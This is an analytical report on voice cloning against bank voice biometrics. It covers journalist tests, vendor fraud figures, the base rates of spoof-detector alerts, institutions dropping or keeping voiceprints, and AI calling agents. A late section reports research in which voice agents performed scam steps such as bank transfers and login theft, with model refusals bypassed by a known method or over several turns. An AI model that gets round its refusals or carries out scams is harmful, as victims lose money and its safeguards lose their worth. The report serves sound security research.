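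Amazon has since withdrawn that voice check, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support. The available explanations point to business and legal reasons rather than the attack. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* says voice biometrics is a marginal product for the large technology companies and that costs and privacy law have held the market back. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. The industry has not given up on the method, and Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced a new voiceprint feature for September 2026.

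Results like these date quickly because both verifiers and voice synthesis keep improving. Wenger and colleagues also repeated an older attack that had fooled an earlier speaker verifier in more than 90% of attempts. Azure accepted at most 11% of those clips, and a newer open-source verifier accepted none. Better verifiers had largely defeated that generation of synthesis before neural cloning arrived. But the clones in the study's main tests came from software that is now at least five years old, and most people would notice that its output is worse than a current clone. In the more recent test by Hong and colleagues, a strict verifier still accepted many clones, which suggests that verifiers have not regained the advantage.

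### Failed attempts and the missing denominator

The tests show that both a twin and a clone can come close enough to pass, even if every voice is unique. One success is enough to refute a claim that a clone can't. Lloyds told customers that a voice was unique to them, like a fingerprint, and HSBC also called each voice "unique".

A handful of successes is almost no evidence of how often clones get through, though. A reporter whose clone repeatedly fails at one bank may try another or drop the story, and few editors would publish the result. Nobody knows how many journalists have tried, so five successes could come from six tests or from a hundred.

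The Azure results give some idea of what the press reports may leave out. The service accepted about a quarter of the cloned clips overall. If every clip had had the same chance of being accepted, regardless of whose voice it cloned, at least one of ten clips would have worked for about 94% of the people (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The actual share was 62.5%, and every clip failed for the other 15 of the 40 people. So the clones worked fairly well for some voices and hardly at all for others.

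Acceptance rates varied partly with the gender and accent of the person being imitated. On one set of recordings, Azure accepted 47% of the clips that imitated women and 8% of those that imitated men; on another, the figures were 29% and 14%. Clones of native English speakers were also accepted more often than clones of people with other accents. The gaps would probably differ with other software, but a successful test on one reporter's voice is poor evidence about a particular customer's risk.

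The journalists had other advantages over a criminal. They knew their own personal details, and Vahl had the right phone in her hand. Good recordings of their voices were also easy to get, which matters because neither Azure nor the open-source verifier accepted any clone made from a noisy recording in the tests by Wenger and colleagues. Anyone could have recorded the broadcast used to clone Vahl's voice, but most bank customers have never given a radio interview. However, none of the journalists was a professional fraudster, and a criminal would have far more reason to keep trying after a failure.

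An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts the bank allows. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one of five attempts will succeed is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), which is in line with the Waterloo result over 30 seconds. With two attempts, the probability is 19%. Vladimiro Sassone, a security researcher quoted in the BBC's HSBC report, argued that a system should be able to decide after two attempts and alert the bank and the customer to any more.

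Such a limit would inconvenience few real customers if the verifier rarely rejects them. A customer it wrongly rejects on one call in 200 would seldom fail twice in a row, unless a heavy cold or a bad line caused both failures. But a limit doesn't help against a clone that works on the first attempt. Vahl mentions no failed attempts at either bank, which could mean that clones had improved by 2024, that these systems were easier to pass or that her voice was easy to copy. We can't tell which from two banks and one voice.

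### The institutions' replies

HSBC defended voice ID, saying it had proved more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases and had significantly reduced fraud. Lloyds, Santander and Halifax also defended it, saying it was safer than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", which ask for something the customer knows. Lloyds also reported a significant dip in phone banking fraud.

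A voiceprint system that lets in some impostors could still let in fewer than a security question does, because criminals can buy passwords or trick people out of them in bulk but have to clone each voice separately. Cox took a similar view in 2023. He thought most customers were probably better off with voice ID while synthetic voice fraud was rare, though perhaps not public figures with plenty of good recordings online.

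But the banks' replies gave no rates for either method, so outsiders can't check the comparison. A fall in fraud after 2016 also came mostly from years when cloning a voice took skill and money, so it is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can do it for free.

The comparison also overlooks that a bank could ask for both. After the HSBC test, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey suggested adding something the customer knows or has, such as a PIN. At Santander, voice ID spares customers from having to remember a security number. A second check would lose some of the convenience that made voiceprints attractive, but a criminal couldn't get in with a perfect voice clone alone.

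Santander said in 2024 that it had not seen any fraud resulting from voice ID, and Lloyds said in 2023 that it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud its customers. These statements carry some weight because customers complain when money disappears, so a large wave of thefts through the phone line would be hard to miss. Smaller numbers are easier to overlook, because the bank's records show a caller whose cloned voice passes the check as a verified customer. If that caller only looks at the balance and a different criminal uses the information a month later, the bank has little reason to connect the theft with the call.

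Counts of known breaches can also depend on what a company includes. In a 2023 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, a Nuance executive called real attacks extremely rare and said the only successful breach of a customer had taken more than a dozen attempts. The Guardian Australia journalist had got past a Nuance system at Centrelink that March. Nuance evidently left that test out, which is reasonable if it was counting crimes, but readers could easily conclude from the statement that its system had failed only once.

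Halifax's 2024 reply repeats the one Lloyds gave in 2023 almost word for word. Both banks belong to Lloyds Banking Group. Lloyds had said 21 months earlier that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices, yet Vahl's clone still got into her Halifax account. The countermeasures may not have covered Halifax, or they may act later in a call, when a customer asks for a payment. Halifax addressed neither possibility in its published statement.

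Pressure from politicians produced only a little more information. Brown wrote to six of the largest banks that offered voice authentication and asked, among other things, what customers could do after passing the voice check and how each bank was dealing with AI. In July 2023, he and three other senators on the committee told the US consumer finance regulator that the replies showed no "uniform and robust approach" to AI threats (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). This was the senators' interpretation, and they had been critical of the banks from the start.

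In October 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) described the countermeasures banks say they use against improper access with cloned voices. Such descriptions are hard to judge without test results. The most useful evidence would be an independent test on a bank's own phone line, measuring the share of current clones accepted within the permitted number of attempts and the share of genuine customers rejected under the same settings.

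## What banks, agencies and vendors have observed in live use

In February 2026, fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, without calling its customer line. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's then chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call confirming the request, in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

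### Frauds in which a clone deceived a person

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, helps explain why the chairman believed the story. He knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice. The message gave a plausible reason Intesa couldn't act itself, and the sum was normal for a deal of that kind. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details. The voice was one part of the deception, but it may have settled any doubts he had.

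The evidence that AI produced the voice comes from Reuters' unnamed sources and Corriere's reconstruction. Neither account mentions a forensic test, so the voice could have been a talented human mimic, though that is less likely.

A spoof detector on the bank's customer line would not have caught the clone, because the cloned voice was never on that line. The real chairman gave the order to pay, so any check of his identity would have correctly confirmed it. A detector on his own phone might have caught the clone, even without a voiceprint of the lawyer. But it would have had to monitor all his calls, and he would have had to trust its warning over his own recognition of a familiar voice.

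What limited the loss was a check on the payments. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted other banks and the authorities. A Chinese bank returned €40 million at once, and the total recovered reached about €53 million. In September, about €36 million was still missing after passing through overseas accounts and into cryptocurrency. (The published figures leave some €6 million unexplained.)

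Other known cases follow the same pattern. In 2025 the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad after hearing a clone of an Italian minister's voice, though he later got the money back. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong lost $25 million of company money after a video conference with a fake finance chief. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes what appears to be the same fraud as a call in which the finance chief's voice was AI-generated. It doesn't mention the video, which makes the case look like better evidence about phone lines than it is.

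Newspapers report frauds of this size, but usually not a family's loss of a few thousand euros. CX Today considers scams against vulnerable people the biggest risk from synthetic speech on the phone. A bank's detector doesn't receive the audio of those calls, because the criminal phones the customer, who then asks the bank for the transfer in her own voice.

### What the attack counts measure

Many of the published figures on synthetic voices in call centres come from Pindrop, an American company that sells caller authentication, fraud detection and spoof detection. Pindrop profits when banks worry about clones, but it also has access to real traffic that academics lack. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 billion calls from 2023 and 2024, and on 130 million calls that its spoof detector analysed in 2024. Its figures for 2024 count quite different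 things:

| Figure | What Pindrop counted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 599 calls | Fraud of every kind |
| 1 in 650 calls to US banks | Fraud of every kind |
| 0.94% of calls | Voices the detector judged synthetic or replayed |
| 0.33% of calls | Voices the detector judged synthetic |
| 0.90% of confirmed fraud | Fraud calls with a synthetic or replayed voice |
| 23% of 4,215 fraud calls | Fraud calls with any sign of voice manipulation, including a changed pitch |

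The first two rows don't measure cloning. Goldstein and Sattar report that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent, but they don't name a source. Pindrop's figures for banks were almost identical, at 1 in 749 for 2022 and, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop report finds 90 voice fraud attacks occur every minute*, 1 in 755 for 2018. Phone fraud at banks was therefore about as common in 2018, before voice cloning became cheap, as in 2022. Pindrop's 2024 rate for banks is 61% higher than in 2020 but only 16% higher than in 2018, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year.

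Pindrop's most dramatic figure is a rise of more than 1,300% in "deepfake attacks" in one year, from one every two days to seven a day, among customers who received more than a billion calls over two years. Percentage increases from such a low starting number are unstable. A later Pindrop publication puts the growth in 2024 at 880%, citing the same report.

Pindrop's estimates of the share of calls that were synthetic or replayed depend on the accuracy of its own detector. Replays made up about two-thirds of the 0.94%, and Pindrop acknowledges that some may have been a television or radio in the background. The report gives 0.33% as the share for both the whole year and the fourth quarter. Its figure of 173% growth in synthetic voices since the first quarter also seems to start from a number that included replays.

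In the first quarter of 2024, Pindrop's detector judged only 0.12% of calls synthetic or replayed. Unless staff removed mistakes before counting, its false alarm rate can't have been much above that, which is far better than the 1% in the Microsoft call-centre study. Pindrop may have achieved this by missing more synthetic speech, and the report gives no missed detection rate.

By the fourth quarter the share had risen to 2.11%, nearly 18 times its earlier level. Some of that increase is probably real. But an updated detector, a lower threshold or a different mix of customers could also have raised the share, and the report doesn't separate these effects.

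The share of confirmed fraud that involved a machine voice is the most informative figure, because not every machine voice is an attack. If 0.90% of fraud involved a synthetic or replayed voice, and one call in 599 was fraudulent, then about one call in 67,000 was a confirmed fraud with a machine voice. The detector flagged roughly 600 calls for each of these, though the ratio is rough because the two figures may cover different sets of customers. Some of the other flagged calls were surely unconfirmed frauds, but many were probably harmless. Pindrop mentions people with disabilities who speak through a cloned voice, callers who disguise their voices for privacy, and virtual assistants that phone on a customer's behalf.

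The share has since grown. In the last quarter of 2024, machine voices accounted for almost 2% of fraud in the part of calls handled by human agents. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that "AI fraud" then rose by 1,210% during 2025, while other fraud rose by 195%. It gives no absolute numbers, and it equates AI fraud with "non-live" fraud, so the 1,210% figure probably includes replayed recordings. If machine voices started 2025 at 2% of fraud, those growth rates would bring them to about 8% by December, which would be a serious change but would still leave people speaking in most fraud calls.

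The calls that Pindrop attributes to AI don't always involve voice cloning. One large retailer was receiving tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month, and a growing number of the callers used text-to-speech. Pauses of 10 to 20 seconds before each reply suggested that a person was operating the software, perhaps to hide an accent or overcome a language barrier. At a healthcare provider, Pindrop blames bots for more than half of all fraud and counts over 15,000 bot calls since the summer of 2025. Pindrop's researchers found no traces of text-to-speech and no lag in these calls, and inferred the use of bots partly from commands that sounded like programming. If they are right, a detector that analyses only sound might miss these calls. The $40 million that Pindrop links to them is the money in accounts exposed to the fraud, not the amount stolen.

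Figures from other companies are even harder to interpret. Goldstein and Sattar write, again without a source, that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose about 30% in 2025. Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud intelligence, and Sattar works there. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by Shufti, an identity verification company, but Shufti includes forged documents and doesn't count phone calls specifically. Pindrop's 2025 report also cites a finding by the identity company Signicat that AI drives 42.5% of fraud attempts in the financial industry. In Pindrop's own data, machine voices account for under 1% of confirmed phone fraud, so the two companies can't be measuring the same thing.

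### Official figures and independent audits

No police force, regulator or banking association appears to have published a count of calls to banks that used a synthetic voice. Goldstein and Sattar's article appeared in the American Bankers Association's magazine, but it doesn't attribute its figures to the association. An official count would be hard to compile, because victims seldom know whether they heard a clone and a bank without a detector can't easily find out afterwards. The lack of official figures is therefore only weak evidence that such calls are rare.

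There also seems to be no public, independent audit of a spoof detector in live use. The nearest substitute is a laboratory test. Biometric Update reports that software from Veridas, a Spanish vendor, passed a test by the company iBeta that required it to block every fake. The fakes were at the lowest difficulty level in an international standard, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would detect current clones on a noisy phone line.

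Vendors' accuracy figures can't replace an audit. Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* reports one such figure from 2024. If synthetic voices make up 0.33% of calls, software that never raised an alarm would miss all of them and still be 99.67% accurate on live traffic.

In a press release, Pindrop (2024) announced that it would reimburse customers for certain losses from synthetic voices that its software failed to detect. This warranty gives Pindrop a financial reason to be accurate and suggests some confidence in the product. However, Pindrop could afford the offer even with a mediocre detector, because so few calls are confirmed as fraud using a synthetic voice. The number of claims it has paid would be better evidence of the software's accuracy.

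An auditor would also need to estimate how many synthetic calls the detector misses, which can't be determined from ordinary traffic alone. The auditor could place test calls, knowing which were synthetic, or have experts examine a random sample of calls that the detector had passed. The sample would have to be very large to contain more than a few synthetic calls.

### How many alerts would be right

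Suppose a bank receives 750,000 calls, of which 1,000 (one in 750) are fraudulent, and every fraudster uses a synthetic voice. The leading detector in the Microsoft study caught 88.2% of injected synthetic speech at a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, the bank would catch 882 of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flag 7,490 of the 749,000 genuine ones, so about one in ten alerts would be correct.

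The result gets worse quickly if fewer fraudsters use synthetic speech. The last row below uses Pindrop's 2024 figure of 0.90%, which includes replays, so it is more likely too high than too low for synthetic speech alone.

| Synthetic fraud calls in 750,000 | Caught | Alerts that are right, 1% false alarms | Alerts that are right, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all fraud) | 882 | 10.5% | 54% |
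| 100 (a tenth of fraud) | 88 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| 9 (0.90% of fraud) | 8 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Cutting false alarms to 0.1% improves the odds that an alert is correct almost tenfold when synthetic fraud is rare. But the figures in the last column are optimistic because they are calculated with the same 88.2% detection rate at the stricter threshold.

Whether these odds are acceptable depends on what the bank does after an alert. Refusing service would be indefensible when nine out of ten flagged callers are genuine. Asking them for one more piece of evidence is more reasonable, because an alert in the first scenario raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 9.5. If the extra check takes three minutes, 7,490 false alerts would take up about 375 hours. Calls in Pindrop's data last almost nine minutes on average, so the checks would add about 0.3% to the total time spent on calls. That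 is manageable as long as clerks keep taking the alerts seriously, which may be difficult when nearly all of them are wrong.

A bank could also act on alerts only when the caller asks for something risky, such as a transfer or a password reset. Pindrop classifies 39% of fraud calls as attempts to take over an account. If these are the fraud calls with risky requests, and one in ten genuine calls also contains one, the bank in the first scenario would see 344 true alerts and 749 false ones, so nearly one in three would be right. But the bank would ignore alerts on calls that only gather information, and phishing of that kind makes up 45% of fraud calls in Pindrop's data.

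The example so far assumes that every synthetic voice belongs to a fraudster. If 0.33% of calls contain a synthetic voice, a perfect detector would flag 2,475 of the 750,000 calls, more than twice the total number of fraud calls. So a correctly flagged call often wouldn't be fraud, and this problem will grow if more customers let software make their calls.

### Which services have dropped voiceprints

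The US standards agency NIST bans voiceprints in its 2025 rules for signing in to federal digital services: "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". NIST doesn't explain the ban, but it appears among the requirements for detecting fakes, which suggests that spoofing was the reason. For other biometrics, NIST requires a physical device as a second factor and recommends a test showing that fewer than 7% of attacks with a fake succeed. The research verifier that Hong and colleagues tested, which had no spoof detector, would have missed that target by a wide margin. NIST's rules don't bind private banks or other countries' agencies.

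Amazon withdrew Voice ID, its call-centre voice check, on 20 May 2026, a year after it stopped taking new customers for the service. Google removed its equivalent, Speaker ID, from its website in July 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gave no reason in its notice, so the published explanations are outsiders' inferences. The consultant Matt Smallman told CX Today that neither company offered the customisation, fraud watchlists or synthetic speech detection that top banks need. He also thought the growing risk of an embarrassing breach had made it easier for them to leave.

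Voice ID did have a watchlist and a spoof detector, so Smallman may have meant that these were not good enough for large banks. The spoof detector gave a score only if the client had also turned on fraud detection. A company could therefore have used Voice ID to accept callers by voice without checking for synthetic speech.

ValidSoft's *Amazon Connect Voice ID Retires* (2025) instead attributes the service's retirement to poor performance in real calls and a requirement to speak uninterrupted for up to 30 seconds to enrol. ValidSoft sells a competing product, and its claim about enrolment seems overstated. According to AWS, the 30 seconds excluded silence and could come from normal conversation.

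The future of Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper is less certain. Nuance had 80% to 90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022, according to CX Today. In August 2025 Smallman said that Gatekeeper had officially been off sale since July 2024, but that companies were still buying and using it, with no end date. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* claims that Microsoft announced it would end support for the cloud version in December 2025 and for the version on customers' own servers in June 2026. Resemble AI is trying to win over Gatekeeper's customers, so it benefits if they believe they have to switch soon.

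The June 2026 date resembles one in *End of Life Announcement* (2024) from Genesys, a call-centre company that resells Nuance products. The notice listed 30 June 2026 as the end of support for Nuance Security Suite, an older voice biometrics product. But Microsoft later changed its plans, and a revised Genesys notice lists June 2028 for several Nuance products. Microsoft will probably discontinue Gatekeeper, but the date is unclear, and its plan for a new voiceprint feature suggests that it isn't abandoning voiceprints.

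### Which services have kept them

Several large institutions still rely on voiceprints, and some have expanded their use. In November 2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page still compared a voice to a fingerprint and told customers that only they could use their own voice to get account information. Cox's 2023 test contradicts this claim. The bank advises customers who talk through a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share the same voice. *What is Voice ID?*, from the Irish bank AIB, made the same comparison in August 2026 and called the service "even more secure".

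The UK tax authority, HMRC, introduced adviser-led enrolment in voice biometrics on five phone lines between July and November 2025, including those for income tax and child benefit, according to its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025). Customers who enrol no longer have to answer security questions. HMRC says it aims to strengthen security, reduce fraud and shorten calls.

HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*, updated in February 2025, tells callers that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". HMRC's stated reason is that it stores them securely in a format others can't use. This may well protect the stored file, but cloning a voice requires only a recording of the person speaking. The notice also says HMRC's fraud detection will stop anyone else from using or copying a customer's voice, but it gives no test results.

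Replacing voiceprints with security questions might not make these services safer. In 2,490 fraud calls to ten financial institutions, Pindrop found that fraudsters passed the questions 53% of the time on average, ranging from 9% to 90% by institution. Pindrop sells an alternative to security questions, and these callers had presumably prepared for the questions. Still, the figures help explain why an institution might keep voiceprints despite the published bypasses, but none of these institutions gives that as its reason.

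The voiceprint has become more important at Australia's Centrelink since a journalist bypassed it in 2023. By February 2023, 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million tax office customers had used one, according to Cyber Daily. Services Australia's *When you call* says customers can no longer use their six-digit PIN to confirm their identity or reach Centrelink's phone self-service, but can use a voiceprint for both. The agency says it removed the PIN to reduce the risk of someone else getting in. Services Australia's *Making it easier to call us* says the voiceprint also opens a customer's record and lets them complete several transactions without speaking to staff.

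Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, calls the method "secure, accurate and reliable" and says the system can recognise impostors and recordings. It does not mention clones or give error rates. The system may well have improved since 2023, but the public cannot tell whether it has.

The Australian tax office also continues to use voiceprints. Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* credits the system with minimising the risk of identity theft, again without figures. According to ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), the office also sometimes creates voiceprints when it suspects unauthorised access to tax records, and it may keep an anonymised copy of a deleted voiceprint for up to 18 months for fraud investigations. A voiceprint can help investigators link calls by the same criminal, but this is harder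 if the criminal uses a different synthetic voice each time.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined phone security at Services Australia as part of a wider review of fraud involving online government accounts. Hawkesbury Gazette's *myGov security improves* (2026) summarises the follow-up report of 30 November 2026. The agency had strengthened its online checks but had yet to show that sensitive requests by phone, such as a change of bank account, were equally well protected. It planned to begin rolling out a new identity-checking tool to staff that month and finish in early 2027, after which the Ombudsman will reassess the phone checks.

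## Voice agents that can place and answer calls

In November 2026, Meta's AI assistant, Muse, began phoning businesses for US subscribers, whose plans start at $20 a month. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions restaurants, insurers and cable companies. Meta's own examples include the DMV, the state office that issues driving licences, according to *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026). A synthetic voice calling a company or agency may therefore be an honest customer's assistant.

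### Access to the phone network

Keverenge compares Muse with several rivals. The Call for Me feature in Google's Gemini calls from the user's own number, and in mid-November it worked only on certain Pixel phones in the US. SpaceX's Grok Bot can call businesses, as well as individuals who have agreed to receive its calls. Anthropic's Claude needs an outside service to make calls, while the startup Instinct offers calls through its concierge service. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Google announced on 17 November that Gemini could make calls and pay bills, with a free rollout in the US and five other countries.

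Other companies sell calling as an add-on. The Singapore company AI Rudder offers CALL-E, which works inside ChatGPT, Muse and several other assistants. In a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), AI Rudder claims more than 80 billion AI calls to date, a total that probably includes much simpler automated calls. Another, Hai Call, was still in testing in December, with a waiting list. Both add-ons ask the user to approve each call before they dial.

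At least some of these services avoid impersonating their users. When a person answers, Call for Me says that it is an AI assistant calling for someone else (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a similar rule for Hai Call. Call for Me also can't complete financial transactions or share health information, so the user has to step in for those (Chen, 2026, *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*). An agent of this kind that calls a bank today is therefore more likely to be waiting on hold for a customer than trying to move the customer's money.

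That arrangement produces calls with both synthetic and human speech. A Call for Me user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point, for example when the bank asks her to prove who she is. A detector that averages its scores over the whole call might still flag her as a machine because the agent had done most of the talking. The bank would need to restart the detector and any voiceprint check when she takes over.

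Developers can build their own phone agents. OpenAI added phone calling to its voice software in August 2025, as announced in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, a newer model, GPT-Live-1, has been available to developers since 10 September 2026 and can listen and speak at the same time. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026) describes a similar Google product, which connects to the phone network through an intermediary service. OpenAI lists Twilio, Telnyx and Bandwidth in its telephone documentation among the phone companies and platforms whose services work with GPT-Live. OpenAI must enable outgoing calls for each organisation that wants to make them directly, and it ends these calls after two hours.

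With these products, the agent's speech enters the call electronically, without a loudspeaker. That should help a spoof detector somewhat, since injected speech was easier to catch than playback in the Microsoft call-centre study. But that study appeared a year before GPT-Live-1, so its results may not carry over to the new voices.

A supplier can also limit whose voice its agents use. GPT-Live-1 offers custom voices, and suppliers of such voices can ask for proof that the speaker agrees, as the Turkish system Alania-2 does. But such a rule only covers the supplier's own software, not the open cloning models that anyone can run.

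### Delay and cost

Agents now answer fast enough that a long pause is no longer a reliable sign of a machine. open.cx, which sells customer-service software, puts the typical delay on a live phone agent at 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The phone connection accounts for 0.05 to 0.1 seconds of delay in each direction. Fora Soft, which builds voice agents, describes 0.8 seconds as achievable with careful engineering. Both companies' figures are longer than the usual gap between human speakers, but a clerk might easily blame a half-second delay on a poor connection.

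These companies have an interest in making agents sound quick. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured typical waits of more than two seconds for a substantive answer. The companies' figures may not measure the same thing, because an agent can start with a few filler words and reach the answer later. Agents also take longer when they have to look something up.

Timing errors may give an agent away more often than slowness does. AI Rudder's chief executive, Teng Ren, describes an agent that stops mid-sentence because the listener murmured "mm-hmm", then interrupts her while she is still checking a date. He says she then knows it is an AI and hangs up, though he was promoting a product that is supposed to fix the problem. According to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), the news site TechCrunch found that many businesses hang up on AI callers. Some of those callers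 had presumably just introduced themselves as AI, so the hang-ups aren't good evidence that people can hear the difference.

The calls are cheap. Fora Soft's *OpenAI Realtime API pricing* estimates that a typical conversation costs $0.06 to $0.11 a minute with OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 model and $0.02 to $0.05 with the smaller version. At those rates, a ten-minute call on gpt-realtime-2.1 would cost about $0.60 to $1.10 before phone charges. GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of whichever model does the reasoning.

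### Experiments with agent-run scams

Two studies from 2024 showed that agents could carry out parts of a phone scam. For *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on five kinds of scam, five times each. The researchers played victims who always believed the caller. A run counted as a success only if the agent achieved the scam's aim on a real website or app, such as completing a bank transfer.

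The agents succeeded in 9 of the 25 runs, or 36%. They succeeded in 60% of attempts to steal an email login and 20% of attempts at a bank transfer, the most complicated task. In many of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard something, such as a password. Successful runs took about three minutes at most and cost less than $0.75 on average. That average leaves out the failed runs, so the cost per success was higher. The one successful bank transfer cost $2.51, and if the four failures cost the same, all five attempts cost about $12.55.

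The study did not test the hardest part of a scam, persuading the victim. Figueiredo, Carvalho and Castro (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested persuasion in a controlled experiment with 240 participants. Many of them gave sensitive information to an automated caller, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about scam calls. The setting was artificial, and people may share information more freely in an experiment than when their own savings are at risk.

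Both experiments used 2024 technology, which was slower than what current agents use and probably worse at understanding speech. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to perform at least as well. That seems right for the mechanical steps but is less clear for the whole scam, since suppliers may also have improved their safeguards.

The evidence on those safeguards isn't encouraging. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle a victim's login details, but Fang and colleagues bypassed the refusals with an already well-known method. Bhatti and colleagues describe ScamAgent, a later system by Badhe that also got past a model's built-in refusals over several turns of conversation. Controls on phone access, such as OpenAI's approval of outgoing calls, are a separate barrier that neither 2024 experiment measured. A supplier could publish how many callers it has cut off for fraud, which would be more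 useful than describing its rules.

In both 2024 studies the agent called the victim, so neither tested whether an agent with a cloned voice could get past a bank's checks. None of the calls would have passed through a detector on the bank's customer line. The closest evidence about agents that call institutions is Pindrop's account, based partly on inference, of bot calls to a healthcare provider.

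### What scale does to the errors

Voice agents let a fraudster make far more calls than one person could. Ten thousand calls of five minutes each would take a person 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Agents can make them at the same time, for about $5,500 at $0.11 a minute.

The bank in the earlier example uses Microsoft's detector and receives 749,000 genuine calls and 1,000 fraudulent ones that all use synthetic voices. Suppose agents raise the number of fraudulent calls to 10,000.

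| | 1,000 fraudulent calls | 10,000 fraudulent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls caught | 882 | 8,820 |
| Fraudulent calls missed | 118 | 1,180 |
| Genuine callers flagged | 7,490 | 7,490 |
| Alerts that are right | 10.5% | 54% |

The detector now misses 1,180 fraudulent calls, more than the bank received in total before, even though more than half of its alerts are right instead of one in ten. To bring misses back to 118 without flagging more genuine customers, the bank would need a detector that misses 1.18% of synthetic speech instead of 11.8%. No detector has come close to that in published tests on phone calls.

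A caller who gets past the detector still has to pass the bank's other checks before stealing anything. If one in 100 of these callers succeeds, the 1,180 misses lead to about 12 losses, compared with about one before calls increased tenfold. A bank can offset that increase by making another check ten times harder to pass, which may be easier than improving the detector by that much.

The calculation also treats calls as independent, which is unrealistic if they all use the same speech software. Detectors fail badly on a few synthesizers, so an operation that uses only one synthesizer might have nearly all its calls caught or nearly all missed. The average of 1,180 would not show how bad the worse outcome was.

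Some parts of the fraud don't get cheaper at the same rate. To impersonate 10,000 customers, a criminal needs personal details for each one and, if the bank uses voiceprints, a recording of each voice. Large numbers of calls also leave patterns that a single call doesn't, such as the same voice or wording on many accounts. Scale is probably a bigger problem where callers need little information and no particular voice, as in the refund requests that Pindrop observed at a large retailer.

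### When the synthetic caller is honest

Legitimate agents make a synthetic voice weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose that 1% of the bank's genuine callers, or 7,490 people, send an agent, and that the bank has a perfect detector. It flags those 7,490 calls and the 1,000 fraudulent ones, so only 11.8% of its alerts are for fraud. That is hardly better than the 10.5% that an imperfect detector achieved when every honest caller was human. If 10% of genuine callers send agents, the share falls to 1.3%. Better detection can't solve this, because all the flagged voices really are synthetic.

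It is unclear how close banks are to these numbers, because no public source reports how many calls they receive from personal agents. Muse has more than 10 million users, but only paying users can use it for calls. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, expects personal agents to greatly increase demand on telephone services. He advises organisations on such changes, and thinks services in the UK, where Muse isn't yet officially available, probably have a few years to prepare.

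One response would be to treat only undeclared synthetic voices as suspicious, since services such as Call for Me identify themselves as AI. This would remove many unhelpful alerts, but it wouldn't establish whether a declared agent acts for the customer it names, because anyone can claim to have permission.

It would also catch some people with disabilities. A person who can't speak clearly may type and let a machine read the words aloud, in a stock voice or a clone of their former voice, and may see no reason to announce it. Loosemore asks whether letting an agent make the call might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that UK equality law requires of services for disabled people. He doesn't claim to know, and he worries that people without a disability will exploit the rule. An institution that hangs up on every synthetic voice would still be taking a legal risk and treating some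 customers badly.

Combining the spoof detector with a voiceprint check doesn't resolve the ambiguity either:

| Caller | Voice | Matches the voiceprint | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's agent with a stock voice | Synthetic | No | Yes |
| A fraudster's agent with a stock voice | Synthetic | No | No |
| The customer speaking through a clone of her own voice | Synthetic | Yes, if the clone is good | Yes |
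| A fraudster using a clone of the customer's voice | Synthetic | Yes, if the clone is good | No |

The first two callers give the same results on both checks, and so do the last two. Combining the checks is still somewhat useful, because few customers speak through a clone of their own voice, so a synthetic voice that matches a voiceprint deserves more suspicion than one that doesn't. But to tell the honest callers from the others, the bank has to know whom the agent acts for, which it can't learn from the sound of the voice.

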